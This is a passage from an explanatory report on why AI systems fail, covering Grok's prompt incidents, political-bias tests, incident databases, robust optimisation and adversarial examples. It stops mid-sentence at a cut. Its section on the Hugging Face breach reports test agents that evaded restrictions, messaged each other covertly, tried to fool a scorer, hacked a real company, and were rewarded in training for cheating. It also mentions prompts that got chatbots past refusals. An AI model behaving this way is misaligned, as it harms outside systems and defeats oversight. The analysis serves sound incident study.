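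xAI has had to explain publicly more than once what changed instructions did to Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025)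 pointed out.

If xAI's account is right, one person changed the product to serve a political aim, against company policy. The change was deliberate, so it could count as an attack by an insider.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI traced this to a software update on the night of 7 July that restored old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations, which remove parts one at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the lines xAI blamed. They include an instruction to be blunt and not fear offending people who were politically correct, and another to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. The second instruction, which might seem harmless in a friendly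 conversation, also applies to extremists' posts.

On this account, the instructions were an old policy and their return was an accident. However, Czopek (2025) reported independently in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions only days earlier, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She also thought that Grok's training and the material it collects had probably contributed. Musk offered another explanation, partly blaming users for manipulating Grok, which he said had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's experiments are a good way to decide between such explanations, but the company ran them on its own product.

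### Companies' tests of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of political bias in late 2025. The Trump administration was then intensifying a campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025), so both companies had a reason to want their models to look neutral.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. One of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looked for five faults:

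- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors, whose worst score was 0.138. Strongly worded liberal questions caused the most bias.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. This figure depends heavily on how often people ask about politics. If, hypothetically, 1 per cent of questions were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 1 per cent of answers to political questions.

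Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent and Grok 4 scored 96, ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66.

The weakness of both tests is that each company chose the definition of bias, wrote the questions and used its own model as the main grader. Each company also trains its models to meet the standard it tests, so a good score partly shows that the training worked, but not that the standard is right.

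Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they share a slant. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4, which had the lowest score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of Llama 4's answers in which one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score of 66 per cent therefore depends partly on which model graded it.

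### Independent tests

In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six models and asked for answers of 30 words. A reporter judged whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* lists the results:

| Model's maker | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 3% | 17% |
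| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| xAI (Grok) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 questions, and if so, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer in the first column. The 30-word limit also leaves little room to present a second view. Even so, the gap between OpenAI and Google is too large to dismiss, and Google's result shows that a model can give both sides within the limit.

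These results are more compatible with Anthropic's than they seem. A model could do well on Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against gun control, but still give a left-leaning answer to a short question about guns. The two tests also used different versions of the models.

A third method produced a much starker result. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American election races in 2026 and told them to name one candidate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent. The researchers used the interface for software developers, and OpenAI objected that most people don't use its models this way. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps initially declined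 to answer, but Parikh said simple prompts could get around the refusal. He also found that ChatGPT searched the web more often for candidates' views on healthcare and abortion, and Grok for their views on immigration, taxes and crime.

Grok leaned slightly left in one test and heavily right in another, and earlier research on it was just as mixed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one evaluation that placed Grok with the left-leaning majority of models and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Some of this variation may come from the testing. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models partly adapt their answers to suit whoever seems to be testing them.

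The leftward tendency also appears on questions from outside the United States. Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues at the University of Copenhagen (2026) gave several popular models a candidate questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election. The models' answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it, and tended to favour certain parties.

### Whose politics?

Some people think developers impose their own politics on their models. *Surprise! These top AI bots are politically left wing* (2026), published by the conservative outlet The Blaze, argues that most leading AI companies are left-wing organisations with left-wing employees, and cites donations to Democrats by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds that Grok, the only right-leaning chatbot in the test it describes, belongs to Musk. The article concedes that nobody may ever know whether the slant is intentional or comes from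 the source material.

The Post's results don't fit well with the view that developers' politics simply pass into their models. Gab markets its chatbot, Arya, as conservative, yet half of Arya's answers gave only a left-leaning position. This makes more sense if the training text or the raters give a model a default leaning that developers can change only with effort. That would also resemble Cowgill's experiment, in which the data explained most of the bias in the engineers' models. But developers would still bear some responsibility, because companies select the text and raters follow company guidelines.

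Others doubt that a neutral setting exists. The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal* (2026) repeats Hall's remark to the Post that most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. Buyl and colleagues go further and treat neutrality itself as a cultural and ideological idea. They worry that governments could abuse a legal requirement for neutral models, and would prefer rules that make companies disclose the design choices behind a model's positions. President Trump signed an order calling for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" before the Post ran its test.

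Complaints about bias can be valid even if neutrality is in doubt. There is no neutral answer to how much a career gap should count against a job applicant. But a firm that uses a model to screen applicants can tell them its policy on gaps, and it can check whether the model treats the same gap differently on a man's CV and a woman's.

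## How is the cause of a failure established, and how often is each found?

If a firm hears that its screening model is rejecting good applicants, its engineers can test one explanation at a time by rerunning the model, altering the inputs and retraining it on different records. Outsiders usually have only a news report to go on, yet they produce nearly all the published figures on how often each cause occurs.

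### Diagnosing the screening model

The engineers need two new samples. One contains 1,000 old applications that nobody used in training or in earlier tests, and the other contains 1,000 recent applications. Recruiters label the recent ones by the old standard, without seeing the model's decisions, which might influence them. If the error rate in the original held-out test was 10 per cent, these are three possible results:

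| Error rate on old applications | Error rate on recent applications | What this makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Changes since training have raised the overall error rate |
| 18% | 18% | The problem began after training |
| 10% | 18% | A bad target is the whole explanation |

If both rates are 18 per cent, the original test was misleading, perhaps because some people's applications were in both the training data and the held-out data. If only the recent rate is 18 per cent, chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the rates, which is more than five times its standard error. A bad target would affect both samples, so it can't explain the gap. The cause could be a change in the applicants or the job, an attack, or a fault in the software. If both rates are 10 per cent, the model may still be flawed, because recruiters supplied both sets of labels and may be wrong about who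 is good at the job.

Sorting the errors by kind of applicant can narrow this down. Suppose the model is wrong about 28 per cent of career changers and 8 per cent of everyone else, in old and recent applications alike. Career changers made up 10 per cent of the old applications but make up half of the recent ones. The overall error rates should then be

0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 8% = 10% and 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 8% = 18%.

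The new mix of applicants accounts for the whole rise, so the engineers have found a data mismatch and don't need an attack to explain the figures. If the recent error rate had been 25 per cent, they would still have to explain the other 7 points, which might come from a change in what the job requires.

The engineers can use the same samples to compare men with women. If the model rejects suitable women more often than suitable men in both samples, the disparity predates deployment, so a later change in applicants didn't create it. If the disparity appears only in the recent sample, the original target can't be the whole cause. If it appears in neither, the firm can rule out a large disparity in how often the model rejects men and women whom the recruiters judge suitable. Small groups are harder to check. If one applicant in fifty is a former soldier, each sample would contain about 20 of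 them, and four errors instead of two could easily be chance.

To test the target, the firm needs a better measure of who is good at the job, at least for a small sample. It could offer a paid work trial to randomly chosen applicants, including some the model would reject, and have people mark the results without knowing whose they are. Take the model that perfectly predicted supervisors' ratings, where the supervisors had overlooked 10 per cent of the good workers in group A and 40 per cent of those in group B. If 100 people from each group took the trial and half of each group did well, the model would have rejected about 5 good workers from group A and 20 from group B. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the hospital algorithm in much the same way, by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses instead of their costs. If the model also does well on the work trial, the target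 is probably not the cause of the failure.

None of these tests can detect a developer's prejudice. The firm could give the same data and target to another team, as Cowgill's experiment did with about 400 engineers. If the new team's model has the same disparity, the first team's prejudice isn't needed to explain it. If it doesn't, the engineers can look for the choice that caused the difference, but that choice may have been an honest mistake.

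To look for an attack, the engineers can search CVs for hidden text, look for clusters of nearly identical training records, and check who added them. To show that something suspicious caused the failure, they also have to score the CV again without the hidden text, or retrain the model without the suspicious records, and see whether the decision changes. Even if it does, the hidden text might be left over from a template and not a deliberate attack. Finding nothing is weak evidence that there was no attack, because an applicant who merely chose his words cleverly would leave an ordinary log entry, and a backdoor has no effect until someone uses the trigger.

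In each test, the engineers compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, where they say that a system caused a harm if the harm wouldn't have occurred without the system's behaviour. They say that sometimes nobody can find out whether this is true. Even developers may lack the necessary records, because they didn't log enough or someone destroyed the logs.

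### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm, or near harm, involving AI. One of its labelling schemes records technical causes. Annotators mark a cause as "known" if they are almost certain that it contributed, and as "potential" if they think it probably did. In July 2026, these were the most frequent labels:

| "Known" cause | Incidents | "Potential" cause | Incidents |
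|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

Generalisation failure is the label closest to data mismatch, but its place in the table doesn't establish that mismatch is the most common of the three causes. The table lists only the five most frequent labels of each kind, and none of them clearly means an attack or a developer's choice. "Unsafe exposure or access" might include some attacks, and less frequent labels in the full database could cover other attacks and developers' choices.

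Even a "known" cause is usually an inference from press reports. Pittaras and McGregor give an example in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook mistranslated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. News reports mentioned that Facebook used neural networks and that the many dialects of Arabic make it hard to translate. The annotators chose the labels "distributional bias" and "limited training data" based on these reports, similar incidents and general knowledge of translation systems. These are sensible guesses, but nobody examined Facebook's model or its data. Annotators also consult the labels on earlier incidents, so one wrong guess can lead to others.

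An incident can have several causes. Pittaras and McGregor's first batch of 41 incidents averaged 3.78 technical causes each. The 68 generalisation failures may therefore include incidents that are also counted under other causes, so the percentages for all causes can add up to more than 100. Just over half of all the labels in the scheme were only "potential".

The labelled incidents are also an unusual mix. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents. In the July 2026 figures, 37 labelled incidents involve self-driving cars and 24 involve face recognition, but only 18 involve chatbots. Models that interpret camera images often fail in unfamiliar conditions, which may help explain why generalisation failure ranks first.

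The AI Incident Database also has labels based on categories developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Of the 988 incidents with these labels in July 2026, 560 were labelled unintentional, 416 (about 42 per cent) intentional and 12 other. The MIT AI Risk Repository has its own tracker, which uses reports from the same database. A language model assigns the tracker's labels, and about half of the incidents are labelled intentional. MIT says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but warns that some labels will be wrong.

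Most of the malicious incidents are frauds, scams or attempts to manipulate particular people, so "intentional" here doesn't mean that someone attacked an AI system. When a swindler imitates a company director's voice, the system works exactly as he wants. Attacks on AI systems belong in the privacy and security category, which also includes accidental leaks and has only 76 of the 988 labelled incidents, less than 8 per cent. Some attacks may be in other categories, though. For example, a labeller might well put the Twitter users' corruption of Tay under toxic content.

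For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two researchers read reports of 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. They labelled each incident by hand with every kind of failure that seemed to apply. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents, while users got a system to misbehave through adversarial prompting in only 19. Poor training data contributed to 25 incidents, and in 6 the developers had failed to foresee a plausible use of the system.

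Those last three categories are the closest to the three popular causes, and together they cover at most 50 incidents, or about 10 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because data mismatch could have contributed to some of the 56 cases the researchers recorded as hallucination. That term means that a model states something false as fact, which describes the model's behaviour but doesn't explain it.

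### Why the counts can't give the true shares

Some failures are much more likely than others to reach the news. Suppose there were 1,000 failures in a year, and the chance of a public report depended on the cause:

| Cause | Failures | Chance of a report | Reports | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 50% | 50 | 60% |
| Data mismatch | 700 | 2% | 14 | 17% |
| Bad target | 200 | 10% | 20 | 24% |

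Attacks cause 10 per cent of the failures in this invented example but account for 60 per cent of the reports. In general, if pᵢ is the true share of cause i and rᵢ is the chance that someone reports a failure with that cause, the expected share of reports is

pᵢrᵢ / (p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ).

Collecting more reports won't correct this, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of reports. Correcting it would require the reporting rates, which nobody knows. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational incidents such as deepfakes are over-reported and that problems in design and development are under-reported, partly because companies have little reason to disclose them. Some failures also go unreported because the people affected, such as rejected job applicants, have no way of knowing that there is anything to report.

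The editors' rules also affect the counts. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal led the government to resign. The database counts it as one incident, but often gives separate entries to crashes of the same model of self-driving car. A cause that produces many small accidents can therefore seem more important than one that harms thousands of people through a single system.

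Researchers also have to decide how far back to look for a cause. Li and colleagues recorded the problems closest to the harm, which makes users' actions more prominent than earlier decisions by developers. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) took more account of organisations. It examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributed many of them to poor organisational decisions and failure to comply with the law. The two studies may differ less on what happened than on which part of it to call the cause.

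A single incident can also have two necessary causes. Li and colleagues found several cases in which people presented false information from a chatbot in court. The harm required both the model's error and a user who didn't check it, so it makes little sense to split the blame into percentages that add up to 100.

The databases are good evidence that particular kinds of failure happen, but they can't show whether data mismatch or attack is more common.

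### Causes outside the three

A system can fail because its objective was wrong, even if nobody attacks it and the data don't change. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an early example, an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Hitting targets scored points, which was the measure its developers had chosen. The screening model could fail similarly if the firm rewarded it for filling interview slots quickly. It might learn to prefer people who were free at short notice, whether or not they could do the job.

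Other systems fail because no model could do the task. Raji and colleagues included impossible tasks in their 2022 taxonomy of failures, which drew on 283 reported incidents, according to Li and colleagues. For example, if photographs contained no information about honesty, no model could use them to judge new applicants' honesty better than by guessing.

Often a task is only partly impossible. Suppose that 60 per cent of applicants with the same features would do the job well. The model can't tell these applicants apart, so it will be wrong about at least 40 per cent of them, however well it is trained. The firm has reason to suspect such a limit if more data and different models don't help, and if experts with the same information do no better. It could then look for more informative features, or stop using a model for that decision.

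Ordinary software faults can look like data mismatch. If an updated application form recorded experience in months instead of years, the model would treat someone with three years' experience as if they had 36. Errors would rise on recent applications but not on old ones. The engineers could find the fault by entering some recent applications by hand into the copy of the model they had tested. If its decisions were right, they would need to repair the form instead of retraining the model.

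People can also misuse a system that works. A manager at the firm might use the interview scores to decide whom to make redundant, although nobody designed or tested the model for that. There could also be a data mismatch, since employees differ from applicants, but it would be odd to blame the data when the manager ignored the model's purpose.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The agents were language models that could use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit security flaws. It intended to keep the agents off the internet and prevent them from communicating with each other. It had also left out some of the safeguards in its public products to measure what the models could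 do without them.

The agents found ways around the restrictions. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service, and that about 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, no human directed the agents to do this.

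Impossible tasks were an important part of the cause. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that couldn't be done as specified. ExploitGym wasn't meant to include such tasks. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other tasks.

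Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the required answers. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR thinks they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on attempts to find solutions online. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

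OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but calling it an attack doesn't explain why they did it. No hostile person had tampered with the agents. The closest thing to an attack on them came from other agents. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after another posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. This resembles a prompt injection without a human attacker.

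Data mismatch explains a little more. OpenAI trains some agents to work together, and it believes this training led other agents to communicate when they were supposed to work alone. But training had also rewarded behaviour similar to the cheating, so unfamiliar conditions don't fully explain it. In its technical report, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to get the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

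Developer prejudice has no obvious connection to the breach. Developers' choices clearly mattered, since OpenAI designed the rewards and chose the safeguards. If "developer bias" includes every such choice, it covers the breach, but also almost any other failure, so it explains very little.

A combination of rewards for cheating, impossible tasks and missing safeguards therefore explains the breach better than attacks, data mismatch or developer bias, none of which explains it well. After the incident, OpenAI tested the role of safeguards by giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. This could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

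OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, although the leaders of its response didn't understand how the agents had been communicating. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as of security.

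This is much better evidence than a label based on a news story, because the investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. It still has gaps. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and describe those agents as often unreliable. They didn't examine the earlier incidents in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the evidence that training had rewarded cheating comes from OpenAI alone.

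## Are the three causes really one problem?

The same error rates can be evidence of data mismatch, unfairness and vulnerability to attack, so some researchers treat these as versions of one problem. They are largely right, but their argument doesn't cover models trained to predict a badly chosen target, and it can't be used to decide which differences between groups are unjust.

### One model and three complaints

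Suppose 90 per cent of the applications in the firm's archive came from people who trained in the firm's own country, and 10 per cent from people who trained abroad. The model is wrong about 5 per cent of the home-trained applicants and 25 per cent of the foreign-trained ones. Its average error is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%.

If the firm becomes better known abroad and the two groups become equally large, the average error rises to 15 per cent. This is a data mismatch, even though the model's error rate on each group hasn't changed. The 20-point gap between the groups is a group disparity, and it existed before the mix of applicants changed.

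An attacker can use the same weakness. If the model errs equally often on suitable and unsuitable applicants, an unsuitable home-trained applicant has a 5 per cent chance of an undeserved interview. If he can make his CV look like a foreign-trained applicant's, his chance rises to 25 per cent. It rises further if he can write several such CVs and work out which one the model will misjudge.

All three problems arise because ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that makes up a tenth of the applicants gets a tenth of the weight. A model that did better on foreign-trained applicants would reduce all three problems.

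A group disparity can also cause a data mismatch. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain their models on data from their users. People whom the model serves badly tend to leave, so the next model has less data about people like them. For example, a service with the error rates above might gain 900 users from the larger group and 100 from the smaller each month, and each user's monthly chance of leaving might equal their group's error rate. The number of users in each group would settle when departures equalled arrivals, at 900/0.05 = 18,000 and 100/0.25 = 400. The smaller group would then supply 10 per cent of the newcomers but only about 2 per cent of the users, even if the model never got worse.

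### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) expresses the common idea in a formula. The developers specify a set of distributions that the model might face, then choose the model with the smallest loss on the worst of them:

min over f of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] ].

U is the allowed set. If it contains only the training distribution, this is ordinary training.

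Suppose the developers could also build a more balanced model, which is wrong about 8 per cent of home-trained applicants and 12 per cent of foreign-trained ones. Its average error on the archive is 8.4 per cent, so ordinary training would favour the original model. The choice under DRO depends on how large a share of foreign-trained applicants the developers allow for:

| Largest share allowed | Worst error, original model | Worst error, balanced model |
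|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 8.4% |
| 15% | 8% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 12% |

Different allowed sets also produce methods that researchers developed for quite different purposes.

To get adversarial training, the developers allow every distribution that they can make by moving each input by at most ε and leaving its label alone. Each case can move independently of the others, so the worst distribution moves every case to wherever the model's loss is highest. Therefore

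max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_P[ max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) proves this equivalence and describes the set by its infinity-Wasserstein distance from the training distribution, which is the furthest any case has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Adversarial flows* (2024) proves a similar result using a distance that becomes infinite if any label changes.

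Developers can also penalize movement instead of setting a fixed limit on each case, as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) do in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) treats ordinary adversarial training as a special case of a wider family of methods for limiting movement, but notes that the general problem often takes too much computation to solve.

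The equivalence helps defend against one kind of poisoning. If an attacker has moved each training input by at most ε, the clean distribution lies within ε of the poisoned one, because the distance is the same in both directions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* shows that a model that does well on every distribution within ε of the poisoned one will therefore do well on the clean one too. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes labels or adds new records.

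### Protection for groups

To protect against changes in group shares, the developers consider every possible mix of the groups. The error rate on any mix is an average of the groups' error rates, so the worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest error rate. In the example, the developers would compare the two models on foreign-trained applicants alone and choose the balanced one.

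In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this method on three tasks. In Waterbirds, a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where waterbirds usually appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network must recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, and fewer than 1 per cent of the training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, it must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction.

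| Task | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

CelebA is a good example of how the causes overlap. A network that uses gender to predict hair colour has learned a shortcut, and it also performs worse on blond men, which is a group disparity. Researchers who study either problem could cite the 47.8 per cent figure as evidence.

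Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) failed on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues trained the networks in the usual way. Large networks can fit every training image almost perfectly, which leaves no worst group in the training data for DRO to improve. Worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1 per cent with or without DRO. DRO improved it only after the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data so closely. They also needed to know which group each training image belonged to.

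Hashimoto and colleagues tried to protect groups without knowing who belonged to them. Their allowed set contains every distribution within a certain chi-squared distance of the training distribution. To calculate this distance, one divides each case's frequency under Q by its frequency under P, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over P. A distribution made up only of foreign-trained applicants gives them ten times their usual frequency and gives everyone else zero. Its distance is

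0.1 × (10 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0 − 1)² = 9.

A large enough set therefore includes this group even if nobody has identified it. Hashimoto and colleagues use a limit of (1/α − 1)² for a group that makes up a share α of the data. For a group of 10 per cent, the limit is 81, which is more than large enough.

Such a set also includes many distributions that don't correspond to any group of people. With a limit of 81, it includes one made up only of the 7 per cent of applicants the original model misclassifies, so that model's worst-case error rate is 100 per cent. The balanced model's is too, so developers can't choose between the two by counting errors. They have to use a graded penalty instead, and even then the worst distribution may combine difficult cases from every group.

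The method did help in one test with people. Hashimoto and colleagues trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then had paid volunteers retype tweets using them. When African-American English was in the minority, DRO raised median satisfaction among people retyping tweets in that dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about real minority users, because the researchers assigned the dialects to the volunteers and simulated the long-term effects from a survey.

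### Do adversarial examples exploit real patterns?

The formulas for attacks and data mismatch have the same structure, but models might still fail for different reasons in the two cases. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the reasons are related too. They claimed that attackers exploit features that do predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse.

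In a two-class problem, the correct label y is 1 or −1. A feature is useful if its value times y is positive on average. It is also robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst change they can to every input. Suppose the averages for two features are 0.8 and 0.1, and an attacker can shift either feature by 0.25. Under attack, the averages fall to 0.55 and −0.15. The weaker feature helps on ordinary data but misleads the model under attack, so it is useful but not robust.

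To test whether image classifiers rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes at random for each photograph in the dataset. They altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, then labelled it as that class. A photograph that anyone would recognise as a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on the altered photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

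The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on normal data and 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version of the experiment, the researchers always replaced each class with the same wrong class, so that learning from anything visible in the photographs would lead the network to the wrong answer. It still got 43.7 per cent right. It could have learned to recognise real cats only from the slight alterations, so these must have contained patterns that real photographs of cats also contain.

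This would also explain why an attack on one model often works on another, because different networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns.

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of replies and new experiments published in the journal Distill. Gabriel Goh found that robust features could explain a little of the accuracy in the version with random labels. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, and in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) they said the comments had refined their understanding.

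Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both sides' experiments. They got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent with the original method. When they designed the alterations to fool one network but not others trained in the same way, the figures fell to 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about as good as guessing. They call these examples "adversarial bugs" because each exploits a blind spot in one network. Small random changes, such as cropping and rotation, restored the network's original, correct answer for about 86 per cent of the bugs.

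Bugs mattered most when the attacker could change very little. With a limit of 3/255 per pixel value, about 40 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected the predictions of other networks. At 8/255, the limit in the main RobustBench test, only 0.2 per cent had so little effect on other networks. This is good evidence that Ilyas and colleagues were right about most attacks at 8/255, at least for the kind of network and attack that Crawford and colleagues tested.

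It is less clear what these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the non-robust features were of little use to networks that learned without labels, and concludes that they are more like shortcuts for one method of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) says there is still no widely accepted explanation. It proposes that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere, and an attacker can change one by altering others that share its neurons. The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) finds that, on artificial data where the researchers knew which features were robust, adversarial training made networks drop exactly the non-robust ones.

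If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, these attacks resemble the failure of the X-ray network that relied on signs of which hospital had taken the image. Both depend on a model's use of patterns that lower its average loss but that a person wouldn't rely on. A shortcut fails when circumstances change, while a non-robust feature may keep working on ordinary data for years until an attacker reverses it. None of these experiments concerns prompt injection.

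### A proposed proof of equivalence

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, tries to prove when problems of fairness, shortcuts and changing group shares have the same effect. He measures bias by

I(Ŷ; A | Y),

which is how much a person's group, A, reveals about the model's decision, Ŷ, once the right answer, Y, is known. The measure is zero if the model treats suitable people from every group alike, and does the same for unsuitable people. Mehta's theorem says that if a model has nearly the same bias on two problems with sufficiently similar inputs, its worst-group accuracy will also be nearly the same on both.

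This can't be right as stated. Suppose the firm's model is wrong about 5 per cent of both men and women at head office, and 40 per cent of both at a new branch, with errors equally common among suitable and unsuitable applicants. Its gender bias is zero in both places, but its worst-group accuracy is 95 per cent at head office and 60 per cent at the branch. The applications could still overlap by much more than the theorem requires. The measure depends on whether error rates differ between groups, not on how high they are. The example is also a serious data mismatch without any gender disparity, so the two problems can occur separately.

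Mehta also gives a formula for converting the strength of a shortcut into an equivalent imbalance in the data. Suppose half of past applicants got an invitation, and a CV template appears on 95 per cent of their applications but on 5 per cent of the others. The strength of the shortcut is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the formula gives an imbalance of

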